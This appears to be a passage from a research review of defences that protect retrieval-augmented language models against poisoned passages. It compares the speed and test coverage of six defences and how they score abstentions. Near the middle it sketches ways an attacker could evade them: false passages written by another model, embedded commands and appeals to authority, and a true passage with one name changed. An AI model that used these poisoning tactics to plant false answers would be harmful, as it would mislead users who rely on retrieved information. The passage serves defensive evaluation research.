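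PRA-RAG was faster than RobustRAG, taking 6.2 seconds per HotpotQA question against 25.9. With 16 passages, its time rose to 72 seconds because it had to compare 560 groups, but comparing a random sample of 200 groups cut this to 12.5 seconds.

### Evasion and abstention

A defence can look strong simply because the attacker didn't know about it. Most of these methods have faced only standard attacks or ready-made false passages:

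| Defence | Test material with false passages | Test against attempts to evade the defence |
|---|---|---|
| TRIS | HotpotQA, Natural Questions, MS MARCO | Yes, with reworded passages, but not by an attacker who knows its models and settings |
| RbFT | Average of TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions | No |
| TRACE | ConFiQA | No |
| ARR | Questions each model could answer from memory | No |
| RobustRAG | HotpotQA and others, in the comparisons above | The guarantee covers any false text, up to a set number of passages |
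| PRA-RAG | HotpotQA, Natural Questions, MS MARCO | No, only four existing attacks |

The missing tests would be fairly easy to design. For RbFT, a different model or a person could write the false passages. For ARR, the false passages could use the commands and appeals to authority that Du and colleagues found to be persuasive. For PRA-RAG, the obvious test is a true passage with one name changed.

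None of the evaluations of the six defences counts an abstention as a correct answer. RbFT, TRACE and ARR are scored by exact match, which treats an abstention as wrong. TRIS and PRA-RAG are scored by accuracy and attack success rate, and abstaining improves only the attack success rate. With Mistral on HotpotQA, PRA-RAG gave the planted answer 3% of the time and the right one 37% of the time. The other 60% of replies were abstentions or different errors, which the results do not separate. For TRIS, abstentions and different errors made up at least 28% of replies.
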